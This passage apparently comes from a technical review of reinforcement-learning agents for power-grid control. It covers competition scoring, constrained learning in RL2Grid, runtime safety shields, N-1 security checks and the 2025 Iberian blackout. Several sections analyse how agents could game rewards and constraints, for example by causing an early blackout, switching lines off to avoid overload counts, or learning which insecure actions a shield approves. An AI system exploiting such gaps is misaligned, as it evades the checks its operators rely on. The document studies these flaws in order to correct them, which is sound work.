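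The weighted sum also lets an agent make up for a loss of security with gains on other aims, which the European rules don't allow. An agent loses 48 points overall if its operating cost score falls from 80 to zero, which is roughly the difference between completing every scenario and doing nothing. Moving across the full range of the warning score changes the overall score by 100 points.

Accounts of who won differ. Van der Sar and colleagues name La Javaness as the 2023 winner and put Artelys second, but they treat the Paris competition and the Delft remake as one event. Artelys reports that it placed first on the final leaderboard for the hidden test scenarios.

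Artelys describes how its agent chose topology and redispatch actions, but not how it chose its alerts. It could have used the simple method in an example agent from RTE (2023), which simulates the loss of each line one step ahead and warns about up to 30% of the lines, starting with the worst. Like the 2021 rules, this method leaves out what the agent could do after the failure, so a capable agent that used it would warn too often.

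Warnings remained the weakest part of the score in later work. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* tested three versions of a system on 208 scenarios from the competition. The best version completed 150 scenarios and scored 88.6 for renewables but 44.6 for warnings.

The competition also tested whether agents could adapt to a more realistic simulator. Artelys' score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining. The test left out the warning score, so it does not show whether an agent's warnings stay accurate on a grid that behaves differently from the one it trained on.

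## RL2Grid: safety limits written as constraints

In a weighted sum such as the 2023 competition score, enough savings or renewable power can make up for a loss of security. A constraint is supposed to prevent this, because the designer counts violations separately from the reward and sets a limit on the count. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to transmission grids. The team included staff of the grid operators RTE, 50Hertz in Germany and National Grid ESO in Britain.

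RL2Grid is a benchmark built on Grid2Op, with a standard set of tasks for comparing learning methods. It has 39 ordinary tasks on grids of 14 to 118 substations. In 32 of them the agent changes the grid's topology, and in the other seven it uses redispatch, curtailment and any batteries the grid has. An episode lasts about 8,000 steps, or four simulated weeks. Each topology task also has two constrained versions, one for each kind of violation.

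### A reward with weights chosen by search

The reward at each step is:

reward = α × survival + β × overload + η × cost

The survival term is a positive constant for keeping the grid running, scaled to between 0 and 1. The overload term runs from −1 to 1, and is positive when lines have spare capacity and negative when they are overloaded. In the unconstrained tasks, it also deducts a fixed amount for each disconnected line, which removes the unearned points that the 2019 score gave for switching lines off. The cost term runs from −1 to 0 and covers energy losses and redispatch.

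Marchesini and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each weight, in the same search used to choose the learning rates, and kept the values that performed best. The weight was 0.1 for survival and 0.3 for overload. For cost, it was 0.3 in the topology tasks and 0.6 in the redispatch tasks. Because the weights were chosen for agent performance, they don't express operators' views on how much redispatch an overload justifies.

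In the redispatch tasks, the low weight on survival could let an agent earn more from a blackout than from keeping the grid running. Suppose that during a difficult week the overload term is 0.3 and the cost term is −0.4 (invented figures). Even with the full survival term, the agent earns 0.1 + 0.09 − 0.24 = −0.05 a step. A blackout would stop these losses, so the agent would earn more in total by letting one happen if enough such steps lie ahead. Whether agents ever face such a week depends on how the benchmark scales each term.

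### How the learner finds the penalty

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the states, actions and reward of the ordinary learning problem and adds limits on one or more cost totals, where "cost" means a count of violations. The agent has to maximise the expected total reward J_R while keeping each expected cost total J_C at or below its limit τ (tau).

The usual way to solve this is to give each limit a multiplier λ, which acts as a price per violation. With one limit, the agent maximises:

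J_R − λ × (J_C − τ)

This resembles the fixed penalty in the earlier discussion of security rules, except that the training program adjusts λ as it goes:

1. The agent runs the grid for a while, and the program records rewards and violations in separate totals.
2. The program compares the average violation total with the limit.
3. It raises λ if the total is above the limit and lowers λ if it is below, but never below zero. In symbols, the new λ is max(0, λ + step size × (J_C − τ)).
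4. The agent improves its policy using the new price, and the cycle repeats.

*Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe-learning software library OmniSafe, describes the idea as increasing the penalty until the policy satisfies the constraint.

Suppose the limit is 50 violations per episode, the step size is 0.05 and λ starts at zero. The first policy averages 250 violations, 200 over the limit, so λ rises to 10. The second averages 90, so λ rises to 12. The third averages 30, so λ drops to 11. If training goes well, the average settles near 50.

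Constraints can help a designer who can't put a price on an overload but can say how many are tolerable. In the earlier example, the blackout penalty was €1 million, but redispatch was worthwhile only if the penalty exceeded €6 million. A multiplier would have kept rising past €6 million as long as blackouts exceeded their limit. But the designer still has to define a violation and choose the limit, and can get either wrong.

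### What counts as a violation

RL2Grid's first constraint covers load shedding and islanding, which means the grid splitting into separate parts. Write 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The cost at time *t* is:

C_LSI(t) = 1[generation < demand] + 1[the grid has split]

sum of C_LSI(t) over the episode = 0

Either event ends the episode immediately, so the episode's total can only be 0, 1 or 2. The constraint therefore works as a blackout penalty whose size the program adjusts. Like the competitions' blackout penalty, it does not depend on how many consumers lose power.

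The other constraint covers overloaded lines:

C_TLO(t) = sum over all lines of (1[flow > thermal limit] + 1[line has tripped after an overload])

sum of C_TLO(t) over the episode ≤ τ

RL2Grid's appendix gives a limit of 0 for overloads and 50 for load shedding and islanding, but the main text gives a limit of 0 for load shedding and islanding. The appendix probably swaps the two limits. No episode can total more than 2 on load shedding and islanding, so a limit of 50 would have no effect. A 2026 follow-up study uses 0 for load shedding and islanding and 50 for overloads.

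The overload cost counts lines and ignores how far each one is over its limit:

| Overloaded lines | Cost per step | Total excess loading |
|---|---|---|
| One at 101% | 1 | 0.01 |
| One at 140% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Two at 101% | 2 | 0.02 |

An agent does better on this constraint by loading one line to 140% of its limit than by loading two lines to 101%. The line at 140% produces 96% more heat than it would at its limit, while each line at 101% produces only 2% more. Operators' time-limited ratings would often allow the small overloads for a while but forbid the large one. Summing the excess loading would be more sensible, because it would rank the single large overload as worse.

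A tripped line keeps adding 1 to the count at every step, so an agent can't stop an overload from counting by letting the line trip. But it can do so by switching the line off itself, because the count includes only lines that the automatic protection disconnects. The constrained tasks also leave out the reward's fixed penalty for disconnected lines. The agent that Marot described in 2020 used a similar tactic. Switching off an overloaded line is sometimes the right response, but neither constraint accounts for the security that the grid loses.

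Both constraints also miss the lack of N-1 security in the example of three lines to a city. At 210 MW, both costs are zero, and they could stay at zero all month.

### How a total differs from a limit at every instant

Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that load shedding and islanding are instantaneous constraints in practice, meaning that they apply at every moment. They wrote them as totals because popular learning methods handle totals more easily. With a limit of zero, the two forms agree, because a sum of counts is zero only if every count is zero. (The training method may still fail to reach zero.)

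The overload limit is a total of 50 over four weeks, and one line overloaded for five minutes adds 1. An agent could reach the limit through 50 separate five-minute overloads, which an operator might regard as a nuisance. It could also overload all 20 lines of the 14-substation grid at once for ten minutes, which is close to a collapse but adds only 40.

The limit also applies to an average over many episodes, so a policy with no overloads in 99 months and 5,000 in the hundredth averages 50 per month and satisfies the constraint.

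Discounting can loosen the limit much further. RL2Grid's general formula discounts costs in the same way as rewards, and its search selected γ = 0.9. With that setting, one line overloaded at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which never exceeds 10, so five lines could be overloaded for the entire month within a limit of 50. The overload constraint is written as a plain sum, under which five overloaded lines would reach the limit in 50 minutes. If the program uses the discounted sum instead, the constraint could be much weaker than a designer would expect from the written version.

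An episode total also stops growing when the grid goes down, so an agent can satisfy the limit by failing early. Suppose an agent averages one overloaded line in every 20 steps. Over four weeks it accumulates about 400 violations and breaks the limit. If it blacks out the grid after three days, it accumulates only 43 and stays within the limit. The overload tasks don't include the constraint on load shedding and islanding, so only the reward discourages an early blackout, and the reward matters less as λ rises. A limit on overloads per hour of operation would remove the advantage of failing early. A runtime shield avoids averaging by checking each action before it reaches the grid.

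### The RL2Grid experiments

Marchesini and colleagues trained several standard algorithms for up to 48 hours each and averaged the results over five runs. In the topology results below, the agents chose from the 50 actions that had kept the grid running longest in earlier simulations. The figures are the fraction of the month that PPO agents kept the grid running, with and without two fixed rules. One rule keeps the agent idle while every line is below 95% of its limit. The other restores the grid's original layout during those periods.

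| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The idle rule nearly solved the smallest grid. On the 118-substation grid with the most hazards, no algorithm scored above 0.28, or about eight days of survival. On the three larger grids, restoring the layout gave longer survival than staying idle with every algorithm tested. Marchesini and colleagues remark that staying idle worked better, but that holds only for the 14-substation grid.

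Agents that could redispatch but not change the topology also performed poorly. Marchesini and colleagues report their results only without the two rules, so the fair comparison is with the "PPO alone" column. On the smallest grid, redispatching PPO survived for 0.17 of the month, far below topology PPO's 0.74. On the three larger grids, it survived for 0.08, 0.18 and 0.25 of the month, somewhat longer than topology PPO. A reward that sometimes favours a blackout could have contributed to these low figures, but it can't be distinguished from poor learning using survival alone.

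The constrained agent was a version of PPO with multipliers. Marchesini and colleagues tested it only on the 14-substation grid, once with each constraint. It failed to control the grid and frequently exceeded the limits. Its overloads were also more severe than those of the unconstrained agents, although one of the two constraints was meant to reduce overloads.

RL2Grid suggests that the constraints made the task harder to learn. This is plausible, because avoiding overloads takes much the same skill as surviving, and an agent that never learns to run the grid will have many overloads. But ordinary PPO reached 0.74 on the same grid, so the algorithm could find a fairly good policy. The constraints changed the signal the agent learned from without making the grid harder to run.

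The multiplier may have distorted that signal. Early in training, an agent blacks out the grid in almost every episode. With a limit of zero, λ rises after each batch that contains a blackout, and under the simple update rule it can never fall, because the total can't be negative. In the worked example, λ reached 10 after one update, while RL2Grid's topology reward can't exceed 0.4 a step. Unless the program rescales these quantities, the penalty soon outweighs everything else. Van der Sar and colleagues saw something similar when a large bonus and penalty at the end of each episode reduced survival for agents trained against an opponent.

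One could test this by training an agent without constraints until it runs the grid well, then introducing the limit or tightening it gradually. The published result covers one algorithm on one small grid, so it is weak evidence against constraints in general.

### Several agents under the same limits

The next test, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), came from a team that overlaps with RL2Grid's. It divides each grid among several agents, because real grids are split between operators and sometimes between control zones. The 14-substation grid has three agents, and the 118-substation grid has eleven for topology. Each agent controls one region and can be restricted to seeing little beyond it. The agents share one reward and one count of violations, since an action in one region can overload a line in another.

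The table gives average survival on the 14-substation grid, with topology actions and two years of test data. Multi-agent PPO is a version of PPO for teams of agents.

| Agent | No constraint | Load-shedding and islanding limit | Overload limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0.18 | – | – |
| Multi-agent PPO | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Single-agent PPO | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Only one of the four constrained versions outlasted the do-nothing agent, by just 0.01. Its policies tended to make a single topology change that freed some capacity and then take no further action.

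Marchesini and colleagues nevertheless describe the agents' constraint satisfaction as "promising", which is hard to accept for the load-shedding and islanding limit. If average survival is 0.19, at most 19% of episodes can have run to the end. The remaining episodes, at least 81%, broke the limit because they ended early when demand went unmet or the grid split. A total of 1 for this limit means a blackout, though it may look close to 0 beside an overload limit of 50.

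Low overload totals are not reassuring either when the grid runs so briefly. The single agent with an overload limit lasted under seven hours on average, compared with about five days for doing nothing, so it had little time to accumulate overloads. It may have learned that short episodes keep the total down. But the other single agent, whose limit penalised blackouts, still survived for only 4% of the month, so poor learning probably explains much of the failure. Overloads per hour of operation would be a more useful measure than the total.

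These results don't settle whether stronger constrained algorithms would do better, because both benchmarks used the same multiplier method. Alternatives include constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep each policy update within the limits. The 14-substation grid would be a good place to test them first, because unconstrained agents have shown that good control is possible there.

The idle rule had the opposite effect with several agents. In training, multi-agent PPO survived for about 84% of an episode without the rule and only about 20% with it. According to the paper, the rule left the agents too few chances to practise coordinated switching sequences. On the 118-substation grid, multi-agent PPO survived for almost none of the episode when it controlled topology.

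Agents that controlled generators and batteries did much better on that grid. In week-long episodes, single-agent PPO survived for 0.67 of the time and the multi-agent version for 0.58, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing. Their reward was:

1 − average loading of the connected lines

Marchesini and colleagues chose this formula because agents learned better with it, but it contains no costs. The reward for topology agents, which can't redispatch, includes the price of redispatch, but the reward for agents that can redispatch omits it. The idle rule prevents some waste by keeping these agents inactive until a line passes 90% of its limit. Beyond that point, the reward doesn't penalize an expensive remedy more than a cheap one. The 0.67 result therefore comes from an agent whose reward ignored the price of redispatch.

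The printed formula for the topology reward also has a sign error. It adds the excess loading of an overloaded line, so a line at 140% would add 0.40 to the agent's reward before scaling. The surrounding text describes a penalty, and the successful agents kept plenty of spare capacity, so the error is probably only in the write-up. Anyone who rebuilt the reward from that formula would train agents to overload lines.

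### What the benchmarks leave out

RL2Grid's developers say that the simulator should test N-1 security exhaustively or with an opponent designed to find each agent's weaknesses. The current opponent disconnects lines at random, and the 14-substation grid, where all the constrained tests took place, has no opponent.

N-1 security could itself be a constraint:

C_N-1(t) = number of listed failures that would break a limit

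In the three-line example, this cost is 3 at 210 MW and 0 at 200 MW. It is therefore positive when the grid is insecure, before anything fails, although it doesn't account for remedies the operator has ready. Testing every line of the 14-substation grid takes 20 extra power-flow calculations per step, or about 160,000 per four-week episode. The 118-substation grid would need about 1.5 million per episode. Training takes many episodes, so on most steps a designer might have to test only the most dangerous failures.

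The simulator also gives agents more freedom to switch than operators have. In a real substation, not every component can connect to every busbar, and only a limited number can connect. Engineers disagree about how often equipment can switch without wearing out. An agent that survives by switching constantly may depend on actions that a real grid doesn't allow.

Grid2Op also handles overloads unrealistically. It disconnects an overloaded line after a few steps, whereas operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. Marchesini and colleagues suggest penalizing the agent for overloads it leaves unaddressed. They also want larger grids, more realistic data, and better models of batteries, maintenance and phase-shifting transformers, which steer power between lines. Some operators plan topology and redispatch together and others plan them separately, but the benchmark doesn't yet reflect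 this difference.

The multi-agent benchmark omits fast transients (changes in voltage and current within seconds of a fault) and the detailed behaviour of protective equipment. Constrained learning for voltage emergencies needs a simulator that includes them.

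## Checking each action before it is carried out

RL2Grid's multipliers limit an average, so they can't stop a particular action. A runtime shield can block or replace unsafe actions before they reach the grid, whatever reward the agent learned from. The designer no longer needs a penalty large enough to outweigh every possible saving, but has to decide what the shield should check and what happens after it rejects an action.

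### Simulating the next five minutes

The simplest check is to simulate an action one step ahead, as every top-ten team did in the NeurIPS 2020 competition. Marot and colleagues took this as a sign that the teams didn't fully trust their learned policies. *HUGO* describes a common version. Once a line's loading passes a threshold, the policy gives every action a probability. The agent then simulates the actions from most to least probable until one brings the loading below the threshold.

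Checking actions in simulation helps choose the action as well as catch occasional mistakes. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert program that chose among 208 actions. The network's first choice matched the expert's only 37% of the time, but its top 20 included the expert's choice in 92% of cases. The network mostly narrowed the search, and simulation could then choose among the remaining actions.

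If an action passes, no line should be above the threshold five minutes later, provided the forecast is right and nothing fails in the meantime.

### A policy with a veto

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) makes this check a hard rule. A policy trained on the 14-substation grid proposes an action, and a safety shield simulates it one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the system does nothing. These details come from the appendix. The main text instead describes a 100% limit and a shield that searches for the closest safe alternative, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

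The tests capped episodes at 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. In the second test, Malik disconnected a line at the start of each episode. The third used a larger grid that the policy had never trained on.

| Test | Agent | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | Plain policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| | Plain policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
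| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| Forced outage | Plain policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Plain policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical policy only | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

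The best evidence for the shield comes from the forced-outage test, in which it tripled the plain policy's survival. But the same test contradicts Malik's claim that the shield's limit is an invariant, meaning that it always holds. With the shield in place, the plain policy's loading still peaked at 1.14 on average. A shield can block actions that would worsen an overload, but this doesn't remove an overload that a fault has already caused.

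### Does architecture matter more than the reward?

Malik concludes that safety comes more from the control system's architecture than from elaborate rewards. The experiments can't establish this, because none of them varies the reward.

The learned policy also accounted for much of the improvement. In ordinary conditions, replacing random actions with the plain policy gained 86 steps, and adding the shield to that policy gained another 23. After a forced outage, the shield vetoed only five of the hierarchical policy's actions in 20 episodes, so it can have contributed little. Malik's training reward penalised overloads and blackouts, which may be why the policy proposed so few unsafe actions.

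It isn't clear what the hierarchy adds. In the main text, the upper layer chooses a goal for the topology, but in the appendix, the two layers are the policy and the shield, and the policy can only do nothing or disconnect a single line. If the plain policy had a wider choice of actions, the hierarchical one may have survived longer because it had fewer ways to do harm. Malik didn't test an agent that always does nothing, which would have helped to settle this.

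Every version survived all 200 steps on the larger grid, so the test was too easy to distinguish the designs. Peak loading was 0.88 for the plain policy and 0.87 for the full system. Malik describes this grid as having 118 buses but only 59 lines. That line count matches the 36-substation grid of the 2021 competition, in which agents had to survive for a week.

The broader claim may still be right. When van der Sar and colleagues varied the reward, it made little difference to agents trained without an opponent, but changing the threshold for acting made a large difference. To test the claim directly, researchers could train the same policy on several rewards, with and without the shield, and compare the effects of the reward and the shield over full weeks with outages.

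### How a safe step leads to a blackout

Take the three identical lines to a city again, each with a limit of 100 MW. The city now draws 190 MW. A one-step check at 98% can approve the following sequence:

1. Each line carries about 63 MW. If one failed, the other two would carry 95 MW each, so the grid is N-1 secure.
2. The agent proposes switching off line C to relieve an overload elsewhere. The simulation puts lines A and B at 0.95, and the shield approves.
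3. Lightning disconnects line A. Line B now carries all 190 MW, a loading of 1.90.
4. Disconnecting B would black out the city, so the shield vetoes that and does nothing. Reconnecting C would bring the loading back to 0.95, but the action list in Malik's appendix has no reconnections.
5. At the third overloaded step, B trips and the city loses power.

The mistake was at step 2, when no line was overloaded. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that develop later and suggests simulating several steps. A longer simulation would not have helped here unless it also included the lightning.

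Doing nothing is a poor fallback during an overload, and a fixed threshold can force it on the agent even when a remedy is available. Suppose a fault leaves a line at a loading of 1.20, and one switch would reduce this to 1.04 and another to 0.90. If the agent proposes the first switch, the shield vetoes it because 1.04 is above the 0.98 threshold, and the line stays at 1.20 until it trips. The shielded plain policy's many vetoes and high peak loading would fit this pattern, though Malik doesn't report what the vetoed actions would have done.

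A better rule compares each action with doing nothing. If the grid is already over its limit, the shield can accept any action that reduces the worst overload without creating a new danger. The expert program that Lehna and colleagues used works similarly, picking the action with the lowest simulated loading even when none is fully satisfactory.

### Testing an action against the next failure

An N-1 check would have stopped the agent from switching off line C, because losing A afterwards puts B at 1.90. Lehna and colleagues used this test in the teacher mentioned earlier, the program that selects their agent's list of actions. The teacher scores each action *a* by the highest loading that would follow the loss of any listed line *k*:

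worst(a) = maximum over k of ρmax(a, with line k disconnected)

It then picks the action with the lowest worst(a). Lehna and colleagues used a grid with 66,918 topology actions, so testing each one against the ten lines that the opponent could attack would take about 669,000 simulations for a single state. They ran the search in advance and added the 300 resulting actions to the 208 they already had.

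The agents were tested on the 24 scenarios of the 2020 robustness track, with 30 random seeds. The original expert program scored 38.44. Adding the N-1 actions raised this to 41.88, and a rule that returned the grid to its original layout in quiet periods raised it to 48.90. The learned agent with both improvements scored 49.12, which was not significantly better, although it chose its actions faster. The N-1 actions contributed about half as much as the layout rule, and some of their contribution may simply have come from having more actions to choose from.

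The method doesn't guarantee N-1 security. The teacher picks the best action available, which may still leave a line loaded to 1.2 times its limit after a failure. An action that did well in one state may also do badly in another, and the learned agent doesn't repeat the line-loss test when it runs, because it simulates its preferred actions with every available line still in service.

Computing time is no longer a good reason to skip that test for a single action. *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* (Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues, 2026) compares solvers for full alternating-current (AC) calculations, which include voltage. The table uses the paper's timings for LightSim2Grid, a fast power-flow program, and leaves out the time to load the grid data.

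| Grid | Outages per action | One action | 508 actions | 70,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses, one processor core | 177 | 0.008 seconds | 4 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 2,869 buses, 80 cores | 3,804 | 0.5 seconds | 4 minutes | 9 hours |

An agent that acts every five minutes could easily check its chosen action this way, even on the larger grid. It could also check a shortlist, but not every possible action. Checking actions during training is harder, because the agent may need millions of steps.

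A linear approximation is much faster. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that uses graphics processors to run about a billion calculations a second. At that rate, the 14 million calculations in the earlier 200-line example would take about 14 milliseconds. But the approximation can't calculate voltage levels, and it becomes less reliable when the grid is under stress, which is when the check matters most.

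*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports that, on a stressed grid with 1,354 buses, about a third of the outages that a linear screen passed as safe would have overloaded a line. Adding a 10% safety margin made no difference.

Manoharan's remedy is to audit the fast screen. The program scores every outage with the linear method, runs the full calculation on a random sample, and uses the results to decide how low a score must be for an outage to go unchecked. It then fully checks every outage above that score. If 15% of a large group of outages were dangerous, a random sample of 15 would miss them all about 9% of the time (0.85¹⁵). Finding none in such a sample therefore gives 90% confidence that no more than 15% of the group are dangerous. The actual method needs somewhat larger samples because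 it tries several sample sizes.

On the stressed grid, the audit needed 47% of the full calculations, and 1.1% of the outages it left unchecked were dangerous. That is about ten dangerous outages at each operating point. The formal limit would have allowed more than a hundred, while N-1 security allows none. Cutting the limit to 1% would take a sample of at least 230 outages with no dangerous ones among them. Manoharan's smallest grid has only 173 outages, so the program has to check them all. Manoharan recommends the method for screening, but not where the rules require a check of every listed failure. Because the full calculation has become so fast, the audit seems most useful for comparing many candidate actions before a complete check of the final one.

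### A learned estimate of risk

*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) replaces most of the simulation with a neural network that predicts the highest line loading that would follow each action. The agent then chooses from a shortlist of the actions with the lowest predictions. On the 36-substation grid, this cuts the number of actions to consider from 66,978 to 512.

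The prediction also influences the choice within the shortlist. A Gibbs prior gives each action a weight that falls exponentially with its predicted loading:

weight(a) ∝ e^(−predicted loading / τ)

With τ set to 0.1 (an invented value), an action with a predicted loading of 0.8 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one at 1.0. The agent combines these weights with its learned preferences, so a strong enough preference can outweigh a predicted overload. In this respect the prior is more like a reward penalty than a veto.

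It worked well on the smaller grids. In week-long episodes on the 36-substation grid, the agent survived for 1,774 of 2,017 steps on average, compared with 1,391 for ordinary PPO. It earned 94.6% of the reward of a program that simulated every action, and took about one two-hundredth of the time. On the much harder 118-substation grid, the agent survived for 435 steps, about a day and a half, compared with 113 for PPO and 718 for a version of LJNAgent that could only change the topology. Each figure is an average over only five episodes.

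Dogoulis and Cordy call the predicted loading "risk", but it is the loading one step ahead on the grid as it stands. The neural network learned to predict it from one-step simulations, so even with a perfect prediction, the method would allow line C to be switched off in the earlier example. A poor prediction could also keep the best remedy off the shortlist, and the method has no guarantee against either mistake.

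### What has to be true for a check to work

| Check | What a pass means | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step simulation | No line exceeds the threshold at the next step | Accurate measurements, forecasts and grid model, and no new failure |
| Full N-1 calculation | No listed failure breaks a tested limit | Accurate measurements, model and limits, and a complete list |
| Audit by Manoharan | With 90% confidence, at most 15% of the outages eligible for skipping would overload a line | An accurate full calculation and a truly random sample |
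| Learned estimate by Dogoulis and Cordy | The action has a lower predicted loading than most others | Conditions similar to those in training |

Grid2Op gives agents the complete state of the simulated grid, while operators in a real control room work from measurements that contain errors. The two-point margin in Malik's shield has to cover the combined errors in measurements, forecasts and line ratings.

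The European disturbance of 4 November 2006 shows why checks are needed and how they can fail. According to a timeline published by EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge, staff at the German operator E.ON judged from experience that they could safely switch off a high-voltage line, and did not run an N-1 analysis. A later analysis found that the grid was not secure. Half an hour after the line was switched off, another line was close to its limit. The staff joined two busbars to reduce its current by 80 amperes, again without a simulation, but the current rose. Many lines then tripped and the continental grid split into three areas, according to ERGEG, a group of European energy regulators.

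An N-1 calculation might have prevented the first mistake, and a one-step simulation might have prevented the second, but only with the right data. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of grid operators at the time, found that the overloaded line had different protection settings at its two ends and that E.ON had not taken this into account. A calculation based on the higher setting could have shown a current to be safe even though the line would trip at that current.

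The list of failures that a check simulates can also be incomplete. On 8 January 2021 the continental European grid split in two. *System separation in the Continental Europe synchronous area on 8 January 2021* (2021), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European operators, traces the split to a busbar coupler in Croatia, a switch that joins two busbars. A check that simulates only the loss of lines, as the N-1 teacher does, would not test this failure. Hunkemöller and colleagues leave busbar and generator outages to later work.

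All these checks also compare settled states of the grid, but switching to a new topology can be dangerous even if the topology is secure once in place. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) treats the switch as a separate problem from choosing the new topology.

### The check can be misspecified too

A shield moves part of the specification out of the reward, and that part can have the same gaps. A one-step check on line loading leaves out N-1 security, voltage and the cost of redispatch, like most of the training rewards. Manoharan's check covers overloads but not voltage, and the main experiments exclude outages that cut off part of the grid, which operators would hardly consider safe. (A separate test on one grid counted them as dangerous and still stayed within the limit.)

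An agent can also push the grid towards conditions in which a check is less reliable. Manoharan compared a simple rule for sharing out generation with an optimiser that minimised its cost. The optimiser had to respect line limits on the intact grid, but its task did not include N-1 security. Under the optimiser, the share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30% to 61%. A screen calibrated under the simple rule then exceeded its permitted error rate, while the audited version stayed within it by running 84% of the full calculations. The optimiser was not a learning agent, but a reward for low cost would give such an agent the same incentive.

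Training an agent with the shield in place could make this worse. The agent would learn which actions the shield approves, and if an insecure action passes the check and earns more reward, training would favour it. Malik suggests using the number of vetoes to measure how well a policy matches the safety constraints. A high number is a useful warning, but a low number shows only that most of the policy's actions pass the check, which may miss some insecure ones.

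A veto also cannot supply an action that the agent never proposes. An agent whose reward penalises the cost of redispatch but not insecurity will propose doing nothing when the three lines to the city carry 210 MW. A shield that tests only changes to the grid will allow this, so the check must also cover inaction. When the shield rejects inaction, it needs another source of actions, such as an optimiser that searches for the cheapest secure redispatch or an operator with time to decide.

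## Fast voltage events: emergency-control rewards and the Iberian blackout of 2025

The competition rewards and most of the checks on agents' actions are based on line overloads. Excessively high voltages caused the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and the final collapse took about a minute and a half. No learning agent was involved, but the blackout is a good test of a reward because a large grid failed in a way that a reward for low line loading would hardly have reflected.

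ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind and the most severe in Europe for over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of that report, more than 50 million people lost power, and some parts of Spain were without it for 16 hours.

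### From oscillations to blackout

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

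In the half-hour before the blackout, power on the grid twice swung back and forth. The panel traced the first oscillation, at 0.63 hertz, to a power converter in southern Spain. In the second, at 0.2 hertz, large areas of the continental European grid swung against each other. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage.

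By 12:32, voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, the usual European upper limit on a 400-kilovolt grid, but then they climbed. ENTSO-E's expert panel gives the main losses of generation in its press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) also covers the reactive power.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
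| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb roughly 100 MVAr less |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW of generation and 165 MVAr of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
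| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, goes down |

Most of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each trip raised the voltage for the remaining plants and caused more of them to trip. The automatic schemes that cut off consumers worked as designed, but they were meant mainly for a shortage of generation. Cutting off consumers does not correct an overvoltage, and Albustami and Taha list the loss of load among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute.

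### What the panel blamed

The panel found no single cause. Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the local voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it produces, so a 500 MW cut in output removes about 100 MVAr of absorption when the grid needs it. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, noted that Spain had for years required such plants to be capable of voltage control but had never used the capability.

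Several large conventional plants also fell short of their reactive-power targets, and their owners faced no financial penalty. Operators had to manually switch shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service.

Spain also had little margin between the highest voltage it allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Its rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some owners had set their protective relays to trip before the voltage reached those limits.

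UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects two popular explanations for the blackout, too much renewable energy and too little inertia (the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency). The panel's simulations indicate that more inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. More reactive-power reserve, however, could have prevented the cascade.

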